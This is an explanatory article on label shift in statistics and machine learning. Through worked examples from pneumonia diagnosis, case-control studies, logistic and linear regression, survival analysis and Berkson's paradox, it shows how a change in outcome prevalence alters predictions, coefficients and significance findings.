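# Label shift: how a different distribution of outcomes makes findings from one population misleading for another

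## Two populations that differ in how often an outcome occurs

Label shift means that two populations differ in how often each outcome occurs, but cases with the same outcome look alike in both. The outcome, Y, may be a diagnosis, an exam score or a survival time; machine-learning researchers call it the label. The covariates, X, are measurements that help to explain or predict the outcome, such as symptoms, age or an X-ray image. Researchers often fit a model or run a significance test on one population, the source (P), and then want to apply the result to another, the target (Q). Label shift can make the result wrong for Q even if it is correct for P.

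Pneumonia is the usual example. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, imagine a clinic that trains a model in August to predict pneumonia from chest X-rays, using records in which 0.1% of patients have the disease. For several months the model flags about 0.1% of patients, but in January it flags 5%. The model is the same, so the patients must differ, but the clinic doesn't know whether the model is still accurate or how common pneumonia now is. Lipton and colleagues suspect the true rate is above 5%, because a model trained on a population with almost no pneumonia will tend to classify doubtful cases as healthy. Lee, Ma and Zhao (2023), in *Doubly Flexible Estimation under Label Shift*, describe a similar model that works well outside the flu season. When the season starts, pneumonia surges but still causes much the same symptoms.

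Suppose, as an invented example, that 90% of patients with pneumonia and 20% of patients without it have a cough, in both August and January. Of 100,000 patients in August, 100 have pneumonia. Ninety of them cough, but so do 19,980 of the patients without pneumonia, so a patient with a cough has about a 0.45% chance of having it. In January, 5% of 100,000 patients have pneumonia. The patients who cough now include 4,500 with pneumonia and 19,000 without it, which raises the chance to about 19%. A patient with a cough is therefore more than forty times as likely to have pneumonia in January as in August, even though pneumonia causes coughing equally often in both months.

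### What changes and what stays fixed

Researchers typically have a sample from P with both Y and X, and a sample from Q with only X. In the clinic, these are last year's X-rays with their diagnoses and this week's X-rays without diagnoses. Chow (2022) acknowledges in *A Semiparametric Efficient Approach To Label Shift Estimation and Quantification* that estimating the distribution of the target's outcomes without observing any of them seems puzzling. It is impossible without further assumptions, because the data contain no information about how Y depends on X in the target. Every method therefore starts by assuming that P and Q have something in common.

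Write p and q for the distributions in P and Q. The joint distribution of covariates and outcome splits into factors in two ways:

p(x, y) = p(y) p(x | y) = p(x) p(y | x).

Here p(y) is the frequency of outcome y, and p(x | y) is the distribution of the covariates among cases with that outcome. In the other split, p(x) is the distribution of the covariates over everybody, and p(y | x) is the chance of each outcome for a case with covariates x. Under label shift the outcome frequencies change and the covariates given the outcome do not:

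q(y) ≠ p(y), q(x | y) = p(x | y).

The target's joint distribution is then q(y) p(x | y). As a result, the distribution of x and the distribution of y given x usually both change. In the invented clinic, the share of all patients who cough rises from 20.1% to 23.5%, and the chance of pneumonia given a cough rises much more.

Covariate shift is the mirror image:

q(x) ≠ p(x), q(y | x) = p(y | x).

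A clinic in a town of pensioners would be an example of covariate shift if a patient of a given age with given symptoms had the same chance of pneumonia there as anywhere else. Researchers have studied covariate shift far more than label shift, and it remains a common starting assumption. For example, *Transportable inference using target population summary statistics under covariate shift* (2026) relies on it to estimate the average outcome in a target population.

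Concept shift is a change in the relation between Y and X. *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) defines it separately for each causal direction. Where X causes Y, p(y | x) changes while p(x) stays fixed. Where Y causes X, p(x | y) changes while p(y) stays fixed, as when a new strain of pneumonia strikes as many people as the old one but causes different symptoms. The definition has to specify what stays fixed because label shift also changes p(y | x) and would otherwise count as concept shift. Moreno-Torres and colleagues considered the problem impossible to solve when both factors change at once.

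One quantity summarises a label shift completely. It is the density ratio,

rho(y) = q(y) / p(y),

or how many times more common outcome y is in the target than in the source. If January's true rate of pneumonia is 5%, rho is 0.05/0.001 = 50 for pneumonia and 0.95/0.999, about 0.95, for its absence. Chow shows why nothing else is needed. The ratio of the two joint distributions is q(y) p(x | y) divided by p(y) p(x | y), and since p(x | y) cancels, only rho(y) remains. A researcher who knew rho could count each source case rho(y) times, whatever its covariates, and the weighted source would match the target. The target's average outcome, for example, is the source average of rho(Y) times Y.

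Lee and colleagues call estimating rho(y) "a daunting task" because nobody has recorded Y in the target, so the two populations' outcomes can't be compared directly. Under covariate shift, the corresponding ratio is q(x)/p(x), which a researcher can estimate by training a classifier to tell source cases from target cases, because both samples contain X.

Every outcome that occurs in the target must also occur in the source, or the ratio does not exist. Lipton and colleagues require this common-support condition, p(y) > 0 for every y with q(y) > 0. A hospital that has never seen a disease has no record of what it looks like, and weighting its data can't supply one. An outcome that occurs only in the source causes no problem, because its rho is zero.

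Data can satisfy the condition only narrowly. *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses* gives the number of malignant cases in three collections: 36 of 78 at Duke, 27 of 103 at Emory and 447 of 449 in a dataset named iCAD. With Duke as source and Emory as target, rho is about 0.57 for malignant masses and 1.37 for benign ones, so the correction is mild. With iCAD as source and Duke as target, rho for benign masses is about 121, and two benign cases would have to represent more than half of the target. The patients at these sites also differed in age, and those at Emory differed in racial make-up, so label shift is unlikely to be the only difference between the sites.

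### Why the direction of causation matters

The best-known argument for expecting p(x | y) to stay the same when p(y) changes comes from *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012). The paper treats the mechanism that turns a cause into its effect as the distribution of the effect given the cause. It assumes that this mechanism carries no information about how often each cause occurs, so a change in the frequency of the cause is no reason to expect the mechanism to change.

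The outcome that a model predicts often causes the covariates. Schölkopf and colleagues call this anticausal prediction and give the example of a handwritten digit. Somebody intends to write a 7, and that intention produces an image. The digit is Y, the image is X, and p(x | y) is the mechanism. If a post office starts to receive more 7s, perhaps because a new postal district has opened, each 7 should look much as 7s did before. Diseases likewise cause symptoms, so label shift is a natural assumption in diagnosis.

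The same principle supports covariate shift when the features cause the outcome. Amos Storkey's chapter in *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (2009) uses the example of smoking and lung cancer. A public smoking ban changes people's habits but not the risk for a person with given habits. Suppose that 10% of smokers and 1% of non-smokers develop the disease, and that smokers fall from half of the population to a fifth. The cancer rate drops from 5.5% to 2.8%, but smokers also drop from 91% of cancer patients to 71%, so p(x | y) has changed and the label shift assumption is false. A difference in outcome rates is therefore not, on its own, evidence of label shift.

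The causal argument gives only limited support for assuming label shift. Schölkopf and colleagues assume one cause, one effect and no hidden common causes, and they present their principle as a plausible assumption, without theorems. Having no reason to expect a change is also much weaker than knowing that there is none. Even the pneumonia example is doubtful, because label shift has to hold among the patients without pneumonia as well. In the flu season many of those patients have flu, which makes people cough. That would raise the invented 20%, and a cough in January would be weaker evidence of pneumonia than the arithmetic above suggests.

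It can also be hard to tell whether the image causes the label or the disease causes the image. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2020) offers a practical test, which is to ask whether editing the image beforehand would have changed the label. It would not have changed a skin lesion's biopsy result, so in that case the disease causes the image. If the label is instead a doctor's verdict of "benign", "suspicious" or "malignant" after looking at the lesion, editing the image would have changed it, so the image causes the label. Two datasets of the same lesions can therefore call for different assumptions, depending on where the labels came from. Diagnoses from radiology reports are harder to classify, since the radiologist may have relied on blood tests as well as the image.

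Moreno-Torres and colleagues define this kind of shift as occurring only where Y causes X. Lipton and colleagues and Lee and colleagues define it by the distributions alone. The distribution-based definition is more useful because label shift can also arise where Y does not cause X, when someone chooses the cases by their outcome.

### One idea under several names

Epidemiologists routinely create label shift when they run case-control studies. They start with people who have a disease (the cases), add a sample of people who do not (the controls), and compare the two groups' past exposures. *Study Design in Clinical and Epidemiologic Research* recommends the design for rare outcomes, where following a whole population until enough people fall ill would be impractical. *The language of evidence based medicine* points out that the investigator determines the proportion of participants with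 the outcome, so half of them may have a disease that affects one person in a thousand. The label shift assumption holds if the cases are representative of people with the disease and the controls are representative of people without it, even when the covariate causes the outcome, as smoking causes lung cancer.

The same structure appears in economists' surveys of choices. Manski and Lerman (1977), in *The Estimation of Choice Probabilities from Choice Based Samples*, studied samples selected by what people chose, such as bus passengers interviewed on buses and drivers interviewed in car parks. According to *An efficient method of moments estimator for discrete choice models*, a common reason for sampling this way is that one of the choices is very rare. Hosek (1979), in *An introduction to estimation with choice-based sample data*, explains how to use weights to correct for the over-representation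 of that choice. Investigators who design such a sample and know the population's true frequencies can calculate rho directly.

The harder problem, in which the outcome frequencies in the target population are unknown, dates back at least to work by Gart and Buck in 1966, according to Tasche (2023). In machine learning, Storkey calls label shift "prior probability shift", where the "prior" is the frequency of an outcome before anyone looks at the covariates. One example in Storkey's chapter is a spam filter that receives a different proportion of spam from that in its training data. Another is the shift of known size that engineers deliberately create when they discard data from common classes to balance a training set, as they often do. *Domain Adaptation under Target and Conditional Shift* (2013) uses the term "target shift", and Castro and colleagues use "prevalence shift" in medicine.

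Researchers in these fields have not always known about each other's work. Lipton and colleagues described the problem as "curiously under-explored" and learned of the epidemiological precursors of their method only after submitting their paper. In 2022, Chow found a similar divide between researchers of "label shift", who mostly want a classifier that works in the target population, and researchers of "quantification", who want only the target's outcome frequencies. The two groups seemed largely unaware that they were solving nearly the same problem.

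### What a study of the source reports

A finding from the source population is often a regression coefficient, which is the difference in the expected outcome between cases that differ by one unit in one covariate and agree in the others. Suppose a study of hospital stays finds a coefficient of 2.0 days for smoking, meaning that smokers stay two days longer on average than non-smokers of the same age. The standard error describes how much such an estimate would typically vary from one random sample to the next. If it is 0.8 days, an approximate 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate, from 0.4 to 3.6 days. Over many repeated samples, 95% of intervals computed this way would contain the true value. This share is called the interval's coverage.

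A p-value is calculated from a test statistic, which measures how far the data are from what the model predicts. Here the test statistic is 2.0/0.8 = 2.5. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) defines the p-value as the probability of a test statistic at least as large as the observed one if every assumption of the model were correct. Those assumptions include the hypothesis being tested, usually that the effect is zero. In the example p is about 0.012, and researchers usually call a result "significant" when p is 0.05 or less. This does not mean the hypothesis of no effect has a 1.2% chance of being true. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a review of 55 studies, reports that this mistake is common even among people with advanced statistical training.

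All of these numbers depend on the assumption that the sample represents the population in question. The estimand is the quantity an analysis aims to estimate, which for a study of P is the coefficient in P. Under label shift, the coefficient in Q is often different, because a regression describes Y given X, and label shift changes that relation. A larger sample from P will narrow the interval around P's coefficient but won't move it closer to Q's.

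## How predictions and regression coefficients change

Bayes' rule determines exactly how a correct prediction changes under label shift. In the source, the probability of outcome y for a case with covariates x is

p(y | x) = p(y) p(x | y) / p(x),

and in the target it is

q(y | x) = q(y) q(x | y) / q(x).

Label shift makes p(x | y) and q(x | y) equal. Solving the first equation for p(x | y) and putting the result into the second gives

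q(y | x) = rho(y) p(y | x) × p(x)/q(x).

The factor p(x)/q(x) is the same for every outcome. Nobody has to estimate it, because the probabilities of all the outcomes must add up to one. This leaves the updating formula:

q(y | x) = rho(y) p(y | x) / Σ rho(y') p(y' | x),

where the sum runs over all outcomes y'. (For a continuous outcome, an integral replaces the sum.) Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, derive it in the same way and call it "well-known". To use it, a researcher multiplies the source model's probability for each outcome by that outcome's density ratio, then rescales the results to add up to one. The model itself needs no refitting.

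### Predictive values and accuracy

Suppose a medical test is positive for 90% of people who have a disease (its sensitivity) and negative for 90% of people who don't (its specificity). If researchers evaluate it on 1,000 people, half of whom have the disease, 450 people with the disease and 50 without it test positive. A person in this group who tests positive therefore has a 90% probability of having the disease.

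A clinic where 10% of patients have the disease then adopts the test. The density ratio is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 for disease and 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 for its absence. The updated probability after a positive result is

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 1.8 × 0.1) = 0.18/0.36 = 50%.

Counting patients gives the same answer. Of 1,000 patients at the clinic, 90 of the 100 with the disease test positive, and so do 90 of the 900 without it.

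A test's positive predictive value is the probability of disease after a positive result. The negative predictive value, the probability of being healthy after a negative result, rises from 90% to almost 99%. If only one patient in a thousand had the disease, the positive predictive value would be about 0.9%.

Sensitivity and specificity stay at 90% throughout. Each is calculated among people with the same outcome, and label shift doesn't change the distribution of covariates among those people. Sensitivity and specificity also stay constant for any other fixed rule that turns covariates into a decision, including a complicated machine-learning model with a fixed cut-off. If the clinic moves the cut-off, both numbers will usually change.

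Accuracy, the overall share of correct decisions, is an average of sensitivity and specificity weighted by how common the disease is. This test is 90% accurate at any prevalence only because its sensitivity and specificity are equal. A test with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity would be right 80% of the time in the evaluation and 72% of the time in the clinic. The baseline for judging accuracy also changes with prevalence. Declaring everybody healthy without testing them would be right for 50% of people in the evaluation and 90% in the clinic, where it would match the first test's accuracy. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, conclude that comparing accuracy directly across samples with different prevalences is generally not meaningful.

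### The same formula in odds

With two outcomes, 1 for disease and 0 for its absence, the formula is simpler in terms of odds. The odds of disease are its probability divided by the probability of no disease. Dividing the updating formula for outcome 1 by the formula for outcome 0 removes the sum:

q(1 | x) / q(0 | x) = [rho(1)/rho(0)] × [p(1 | x) / p(0 | x)].

Label shift multiplies everyone's odds by the same constant. In the example, the constant is 0.2/1.8 = 1/9, so the odds after a positive result fall from 9:1 to 1:1.

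Since the constant is the same for everyone, updating doesn't change which patients the model ranks as more likely to have the disease. But a doctor who uses the uncorrected model in the clinic needs a different threshold for treatment. To treat patients who are more likely than not to have the disease, the doctor would use a threshold of 50% in the source and 90% in the clinic. With three or more outcomes, even the ranking can change, because the other outcomes may have density ratios that differ from one another.

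Saerens and colleagues measured how much the correction improves accuracy. They trained a small neural network on 500 simulated cases from each of two classes, then tested it on sets of 1,000 cases in which the first class made up from 10% to 90%. When that class made up 10%, the uncorrected network classified 90.1% of cases correctly, and applying the formula with the true class frequencies raised this to 94.0%. At 90%, the gain was similar, from 88.5% to 92.0%. Between 40% and 60%, the correction barely improved accuracy.

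The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), a popular measure of performance, does not detect this problem. The AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen case with the disease above a randomly chosen case without it. It depends only on the ranking, so it stays the same under label shift, even though the predicted probabilities may be badly wrong. Flores and colleagues warn that AUC often overstates how reliable a model's scores are in practice, especially when conditions differ from those in which the model was developed.

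The updating formula also needs correct source probabilities, and it can magnify errors in them. Suppose the true probability in the source is 90% but the model gives 95%. Dividing the odds by nine turns the model's figure into 68%, when the right answer is 50%, so an error of 5 percentage points grows to 18. With neural networks, dividing by the training proportions may also be the wrong correction. *Effect of class proportion shifts on classifier curvature* (2026), which applies the formula to a ten-class classifier, points out that the proportions in the training data need not match the class frequencies implicit in the model's predictions.

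### Why logistic slopes survive

Logistic regression is the standard model for an outcome with two values. It assumes that the logarithm of the odds is a straight-line function of the covariates:

ln[p(1 | x) / p(0 | x)] = a + bx.

Here a is the intercept and b is the slope. Raising x by one unit multiplies the odds by e^b, which is the odds ratio. Taking logarithms of the odds formula shows what happens in the target:

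ln[q(1 | x) / q(0 | x)] = a + ln[rho(1)/rho(0)] + bx.

Under label shift, a logistic model that is correct in the source is also correct in the target, with the same slope. Only the intercept changes, by a constant that can be calculated from the two outcome frequencies. The same is true of a model with many covariates.

In the invented pneumonia clinic, let x equal 1 for a patient who coughs and 0 for one who doesn't. The odds ratio is 36 in both August and January, so the slope is ln 36, or about 3.58, in both months. The intercept rises from -8.99 in August to -5.02 in January. The difference of about 3.96 is the logarithm of 50/0.95, the ratio of the two density ratios.

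Other measures for comparing the same patients are less stable. In August the probability of pneumonia is 0.45% with a cough and 0.01% without, a risk difference of 0.44 percentage points. In January the probabilities are 19.1% and 0.7%, and the difference is 18.5 points. The risk ratio, which divides one probability by the other, falls from about 36 to 29. In August it is close to the odds ratio because odds and probabilities are nearly equal when a disease is rare. *Graphical Models for Inference Under Outcome-Dependent Sampling* (2011) concentrates on odds ratios as measures of causal effects because they do not depend on how common the outcome is.

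The classical result comes from Prentice and Pyke (1979), who showed in *Logistic Disease Incidence Models and Case-Control Studies* that epidemiologists can fit an ordinary logistic model to case-control data as if they had followed a whole population over time. The odds ratios and their standard errors are valid, so tests and confidence intervals for the slopes are too, even though the study design sets the number of cases. According to King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, epidemiologists usually cite Prentice and Pyke for this result, while econometricians cite Manski and Lerman, who credited an unpublished comment by Daniel McFadden.

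King and Zeng brought the correction to political science, where the rare outcome is often war. Their data contained 303,814 observations, each a pair of countries in one year, and only 1,042 of the pairs were at war. They recommend collecting all the wars and only a small random sample of the peaceful pairs, which can save as much as 99% of the variable cost of data collection. The slopes need no adjustment, and the corrected intercept is

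a - ln[((1 - q(1)) / q(1)) × (p(1) / (1 - p(1)))],

where p(1) is the share of wars in the sample and q(1) is their share in the full population. If a researcher kept equal numbers of wars and peaceful pairs, the second fraction would be 1 and the first about 291, so the correction would subtract 5.67. Without it, the model would overstate the odds of every war by a factor of 291.

The same correction works for any model whose last step is a logistic function. King and Zeng note that in a neural network of this kind, only the constant term in the output layer has to change. The correction does not work for probit regression, a close relative of logistic regression that uses the normal distribution. Multiplying all the odds in a probit model by a constant produces a curve that no probit model can fit exactly, so the probit slopes change as well.

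Researchers can also find the constant without using the source frequencies. *Recalibration of Predictive Models as Approximate Probabilistic Updates* (2021) analyses the "logit shift", which multiplies everyone's odds by the same number, chosen so that the predicted probabilities add up to a known total. In a logistic model, this also changes only the intercept. Of all the adjustments that reach the total, it changes the predictions least, as measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart probabilities are. If the source model is right and label shift holds, a logit shift to the true number of cases in a large target sample should give almost the same constant as King and Zeng's formula. If the two constants clearly differ, at least one of those assumptions is false.

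### When the logistic model is wrong

Label shift leaves the slopes unchanged only if the logistic model is correct, and the model can be wrong in ordinary situations. Suppose a blood measurement is normally distributed among both sick and healthy people. If the two groups have different averages but the same variance, the log odds of disease are a straight line in that measurement. If the measurement varies more among the sick, the log odds follow a curve. A researcher who fits a straight line anyway will get a slope that depends on which part of the curve the line fits best, and that part changes with the proportion of sick people in the data.

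Scott (2006), in *The Analysis of Population-based Case Control Studies*, gives an example based loosely on a study of meningitis among young children in Auckland. In the whole population one child in 400 is a case, and the true log odds are

-9.21 + 4x - 0.6x².

The slope of this curve is 4 - 1.2x, which gets smaller as x increases. In a study with equal numbers of cases and controls, a straight-line logistic model has a slope of 2.61, the curve's slope at x = 1.16. The same model fitted to the whole population has a slope of 1.89, the curve's slope at x = 1.76. The apparent odds ratio for one unit of x therefore drops from about 13.6 to 6.6, even though children with the same outcome are alike in both datasets. When Scott made the curve bend upwards instead, the slope rose from 2.77 with equal numbers to 3.25 in the population.

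The fitted slope always matches the curve's slope at a point between the average x of the controls and the average x of the cases. The rarer the cases, the closer this point is to the cases' average. Both slopes in the first example therefore describe something real, but for children at different levels of risk. Leaving out a relevant covariate has a similar but somewhat smaller effect.

Researchers could easily overlook a curve like this. Scott chose the amount of curvature so that a standard test on 200 cases and 200 controls would detect it only about half the time. A logistic model can therefore pass such a test in the source and have noticeably different slopes in the target.

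Xie and Manski (1989), in *The Logit Model and Response-Based Samples*, criticised researchers who assumed a logistic model because it made their sampling method harmless. They advised against this unless the researcher "really believes" the model, and preferred to weight each case by rho(y), which aims for the best logistic approximation in the target population. But weighting makes estimates less precise, and Scott and Wild (2002), in *On the robustness of weighted methods for fitting models to case–control data*, conclude that its reputation for greater robustness is "not always justified".

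Even a correct logistic model can give misleading coefficients if cases with the same outcome differ between the two populations. King and Zeng describe a study that takes its liver cancer patients from a local hospital and its controls at random from the whole United States. The patients had to seek medical care, find the right specialist and take the right tests, and the controls did not. The coefficients would therefore mix the causes of liver cancer with the causes of getting a diagnosis, and correcting the intercept would not separate them.

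### Linear coefficients

Slopes in linear regression usually change even when the model is exactly right in both populations. Suppose Y is a patient's true blood sugar level and X is the reading from a cheap meter. Y is normally distributed with variance v, and X equals Y plus a random error with variance 1. Label shift holds if the meter works equally well in both populations.

The slope of Y on X is their covariance divided by the variance of X. The covariance is v, because the error is unrelated to Y, and the variance of X is v + 1. The slope is therefore

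v / (v + 1),

which is 0.8 when v is 4 and 0.5 when v is 1. If the average level is 10 in both populations, a reading of 13 leads to a prediction of 12.4 where v is 4 and 11.5 where v is 1. The meter hasn't changed, but in the second population high levels are rarer, so more of the high readings are errors.

A change in the average of Y moves the intercept but not the slope. The intercept equals the average divided by v + 1. With v at 4, the slope is 0.8, and raising the average from 10 to 15 moves the intercept from 2 to 3, so every prediction rises by 1. Matching averages therefore don't guarantee that a study has the right linear slopes for the target, and a study may have the right ones even if its population has a higher average outcome. These results depend on the normal distribution. If the target's outcomes are not normally distributed, the best prediction of Y is not a straight line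 in X.

This separation isn't possible for an outcome with two values, because its average determines its variance. In a linear regression of pneumonia on coughing, the slope equals the risk difference, which grows from 0.0044 in August to 0.185 in January.

In the blood sugar example, the variance of Y among patients with the same reading equals the slope, v/(v + 1), so the slope divided by this variance is 1 in both populations. This quotient plays the same role as the slope in a logistic regression. Both come from the odds ratio function, which compares how often pairs of values of X and Y occur together and extends the odds ratio to outcomes with any number of values. Under label shift, this function is the same in source and target. *Asymptotic inference for semiparametric association models* (2009) explains that, under mild conditions, the function and the separate distributions of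 X and Y together determine the whole joint distribution. However, researchers seldom report the quotient and instead report the slope, which depends on how much the outcome varies.

### Survival coefficients

Survival models describe the time until an event, such as death or discharge from hospital. The most common type, the proportional hazards model, assumes that a covariate multiplies the hazard by the same number at all times. The hazard is the rate at which the event happens among people who have not yet had it.

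Label shift can break that assumption. Suppose that among all patients admitted to a hospital, non-smokers leave at a constant rate of 0.2 per day and smokers at 0.1 per day, so their average stays are 5 and 10 days and the hazard ratio is 2. A researcher recruits patients who are in the hospital on a given day and records the full length of their stays. A ten-day stay is ten times as likely as a one-day stay to include that day, so long stays are over-represented. This is label shift with a known pattern, because rho(t) is proportional to 1/t when the target population is all admissions.

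In the researcher's sample, the hazard ratio starts at 4 for the shortest stays, falls to about 2.7 by day ten and gradually approaches 2. Because the ratio changes, the proportional hazards model is wrong for the sample, even though it is correct for all admissions, and a single coefficient from the sample will overstate the difference. Statisticians call such data length-biased. *Pseudo‐Observation Approach for Length‐Biased Cox Proportional Hazards Model* (Akbari, Nakhaei Rad and Chen, 2025) compares four methods for estimating the coefficients from length-biased data.

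Some survival coefficients carry over. The sample doubles the average stay in both groups, to 10 and 20 days, so smokers still stay twice as long. An accelerated failure time model, in which a covariate multiplies the survival time, would keep its coefficient here because rho(t) is a power of t. A shift of another shape would generally change that coefficient.

In *Survival analysis under label shift*, Zong, Ma and Van Keilegom (2025) estimate new coefficients for the target population. They assume a survival model for that population, where nobody has recorded survival times, and fit it using the source population's outcomes and the covariates from both populations. Their method covers proportional hazards and accelerated failure time models, among others.

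### Which quantities carry over

The table assumes that label shift holds exactly. Its numbers come from the examples above.

| Quantity | Effect of label shift | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity and specificity of a fixed rule | Stay the same | 90% at any prevalence |
| Odds ratios in a correct logistic model | Stay the same | 36 for a cough in August and January |
| Ranking by predicted probability, with two outcomes | Stays the same | All odds divided by 9 |
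| Intercept of a correct logistic model | Changes by a known constant | -8.99 to -5.02 |
| Predicted probabilities | Change | Pneumonia given a cough: 0.45% to 19% |
| Predictive values | Change | Positive: 90% to 50% |
| Accuracy | Usually changes | 80% to 72% for the less specific test |
| Means of outcomes and covariates | Usually change | Share of patients who cough: 20.1% to 23.5% |
| Risk differences | Usually change | 0.44 to 18.5 percentage points |
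| Slopes in an incorrect logistic model | Usually change | 2.61 to 1.89 |
| Linear regression slopes | Usually change | 0.8 to 0.5 |
| Survival coefficients | Mostly change | Constant hazard ratio of 2 in all admissions, but between 4 and 2 in the sample |

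## How false and missed findings arise

Label shift cannot create an effect where there is none. Suppose that in the source, among patients of the same age, eye colour has no bearing on the chance of pneumonia. The updating formula uses only each patient's source probabilities and the density ratios. Neither depends on eye colour here, so eye colour has no bearing on the chance of pneumonia in the target either. Write x₁ for the covariate in question and x₂ for the others. If p(y | x₁, x₂) = p(y | x₂), then

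q(y | x₁, x₂) = rho(y) p(y | x₂) / Σ rho(y') p(y' | x₂),

and the right-hand side does not contain x₁. Statisticians say that Y is conditionally independent of x₁ given x₂, and label shift preserves this property.

The argument also works in reverse if every outcome in the source occurs in the target, because a researcher can then divide by rho(y) instead of multiplying. If a source outcome never occurs in the target, an effect can disappear there. For example, among a source hospital's patients with stairs at home, 10% might die, 60% go home and 30% go to a nursing home, compared with 12%, 72% and 16% of patients without stairs. Stairs matter in the source, but in a target without nursing home discharges, one patient in seven dies and the rest go home, with or without stairs.

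If the two populations contain the same outcomes, a test of "no effect" that is valid in the source is also valid for the target. *Graphical Models for Inference Under Outcome-Dependent Sampling* uses conditional independence in this way to test for associations.

A finding of no effect is only sure to hold in the target population if the treatment has no effect on any part of the outcome's distribution. Suppose untreated patients in the source population always stay in hospital for 5 days, while treated patients stay for 2 or 8 days with equal probability. Both averages are 5 days, so a linear regression correctly gives the treatment a coefficient of zero. If the density ratio is twice as high for 8-day stays as for 2-day stays, treated patients in the target stay for 6 days on average. If it is twice as high for 2-day stays, they stay for 4 days on average.

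Researchers can still reach wrong conclusions about significance in the target population, as Zong and colleagues did for two covariates in liver transplant data when they ignored the shift. The coefficient may differ between the populations, or it may be the same but harder to detect in one of them. A study may also examine how two covariates are related, which label shift does not preserve. Or it may use a wrong model.

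### When the coefficient differs

A confidence interval from the source is an interval for the source's coefficient. How often it also contains the target's depends on the distance between the two coefficients, measured in standard errors. Call this distance d. For an estimate with a normal distribution, a 95% interval contains the target's coefficient with probability

Φ(1.96 - d) - Φ(-1.96 - d),

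where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z.

In the earlier example of hospital stays, the standard error of the smoking coefficient was 0.8 days. If the true coefficient is 2.0 days in the source and 1.2 in the target, the difference is one standard error. Quadrupling the number of patients would halve the standard error but leave the difference at 0.8 days, which would then be two standard errors.

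| Size of the study | Standard error | Distance in standard errors | Coverage of the target's coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 1 | 83% |
| 4 times as large | 0.4 | 2 | 48% |
| 16 times as large | 0.2 | 4 | 2% |

More data from the source population therefore make the problem worse. The small study's confidence interval is wide enough that it often includes the target population's coefficient, but the large study's interval is narrow and centers on the source's coefficient, which is different. The source data would not reveal this, because the intervals from all three studies cover the source's own coefficient 95% of the time.

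In this example smoking lengthens stays in both populations, so only the size of the effect is wrong. If the target's coefficient is zero, as it can be for a difference in averages, the same percentages give the rate of false findings. A source study whose coefficient lies one standard error from zero will reject zero 17% of the time instead of 5%, and 52% of the time with four times the data. If the source's coefficient is zero and the target's is not, the study will usually miss the target's effect, however many patients it includes.

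Weighting the source with the wrong density ratio causes the same trouble. Lee and colleagues note that the resulting estimate is likely to be biased, and the size of the bias can be calculated for their simulation design. The outcome is normally distributed with variance 1 in both populations, and its mean is 0 in the source and 1 in the target. The true density ratio is proportional to exp(y), and the wrong one is proportional to exp(1.2y). Weighting with the wrong ratio gives a mean of 1.2, which is 0.2 too high, whereas ignoring the shift gives a mean that is 1 too low. By the usual large-sample formula, the 0.2 error equals one standard error with about 260 source observations and two with about 1,030. An approximate correction that is good enough for a small study can therefore be misleading in a larger one, because the bias stays the same as the standard error shrinks.

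### The same effect with different precision

An odds ratio can be identical in two populations and still be significant in only one. Suppose 50% of people without a disease and 60% of people with it have had some exposure, so that the odds ratio is 1.5. A study of 1,000 people in which half are cases would typically contain 300 exposed and 200 unexposed cases, and 250 exposed and 250 unexposed controls. The standard error of the log odds ratio is the square root of the sum of the reciprocals of these four counts:

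√(1/300 + 1/200 + 1/250 + 1/250) = 0.128.

The logarithm of 1.5 is 0.405, so the test statistic is about 3.2 and the p-value about 0.002. If only 5% of the 1,000 people are cases, the typical counts are 30, 20, 475 and 475. The standard error rises to 0.296, the test statistic falls to about 1.4, and the p-value rises to about 0.17.

Most of the uncertainty in the second study comes from having only 50 cases, and the 450 extra controls do little to reduce it. The second study would need about 5,400 people to match the precision of the study with equal numbers of cases and controls. With 1,000 people, a test at the 5% significance level would detect the effect about 89% of the time if half are cases, and about 28% of the time if 5% are cases.

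The confidence intervals run from about 1.2 to 1.9 in the study with equal numbers and from 0.8 to 2.7 in the study with few cases, so both are compatible with an odds ratio of 1.5. A researcher who compared only the two p-values might wrongly conclude that the exposure matters in one population but not in the other. A non-significant result from a source where the outcome is rare is weak evidence that the effect is absent from a target where the outcome is common.

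### Associations between covariates

Label shift usually changes the distribution of the covariates in the population as a whole, because that distribution is an average over the outcomes:

p(x) = Σ p(y) p(x | y).

Changing the outcome frequencies changes the weights of the groups in this average, so covariates that are independent in one population can be related in another.

Suppose half of the target population carries a gene variant, half has high blood pressure, and the two are independent. The risk of stroke is 2% for people with neither and 10% for people with either or both. Of 10,000 people, 2,500 have neither, and 50 of these have a stroke. Another 2,500 have only the variant, 2,500 have only high blood pressure, and 2,500 have both. In each of these three groups, 250 people have a stroke, so the overall rate is 8%.

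A source sample of 500 people with a stroke and 500 without would include about 164 people with neither the variant nor high blood pressure, and about 279 each with only the variant, only high blood pressure, or both. People with neither are scarce because they rarely have strokes and the sample heavily over-represents people who do. In this sample, 63% of people without the variant have high blood pressure, compared with 50% of people who carry it. The odds ratio is 0.59 and the test statistic is about -4. The variant and high blood pressure are unrelated in the target population, but the sample appears to give strong evidence that the variant protects against high blood pressure.

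Two unrelated diseases can be associated among hospital patients because either one can bring a person to hospital. Statisticians call this pattern Berkson's paradox, after Joseph Berkson, who described it in 1946. Geneticists have similarly found that variants that raise the risk of type 2 diabetes can be associated with a lower body mass index when researchers look only at people with diabetes, or only at people without it.

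The false association can also go in the other direction, depending on how the two causes combine. If people with both the variant and high blood pressure had a stroke risk of 50% instead of 10%, the odds ratio in a sample with equal numbers would be about 1.62.

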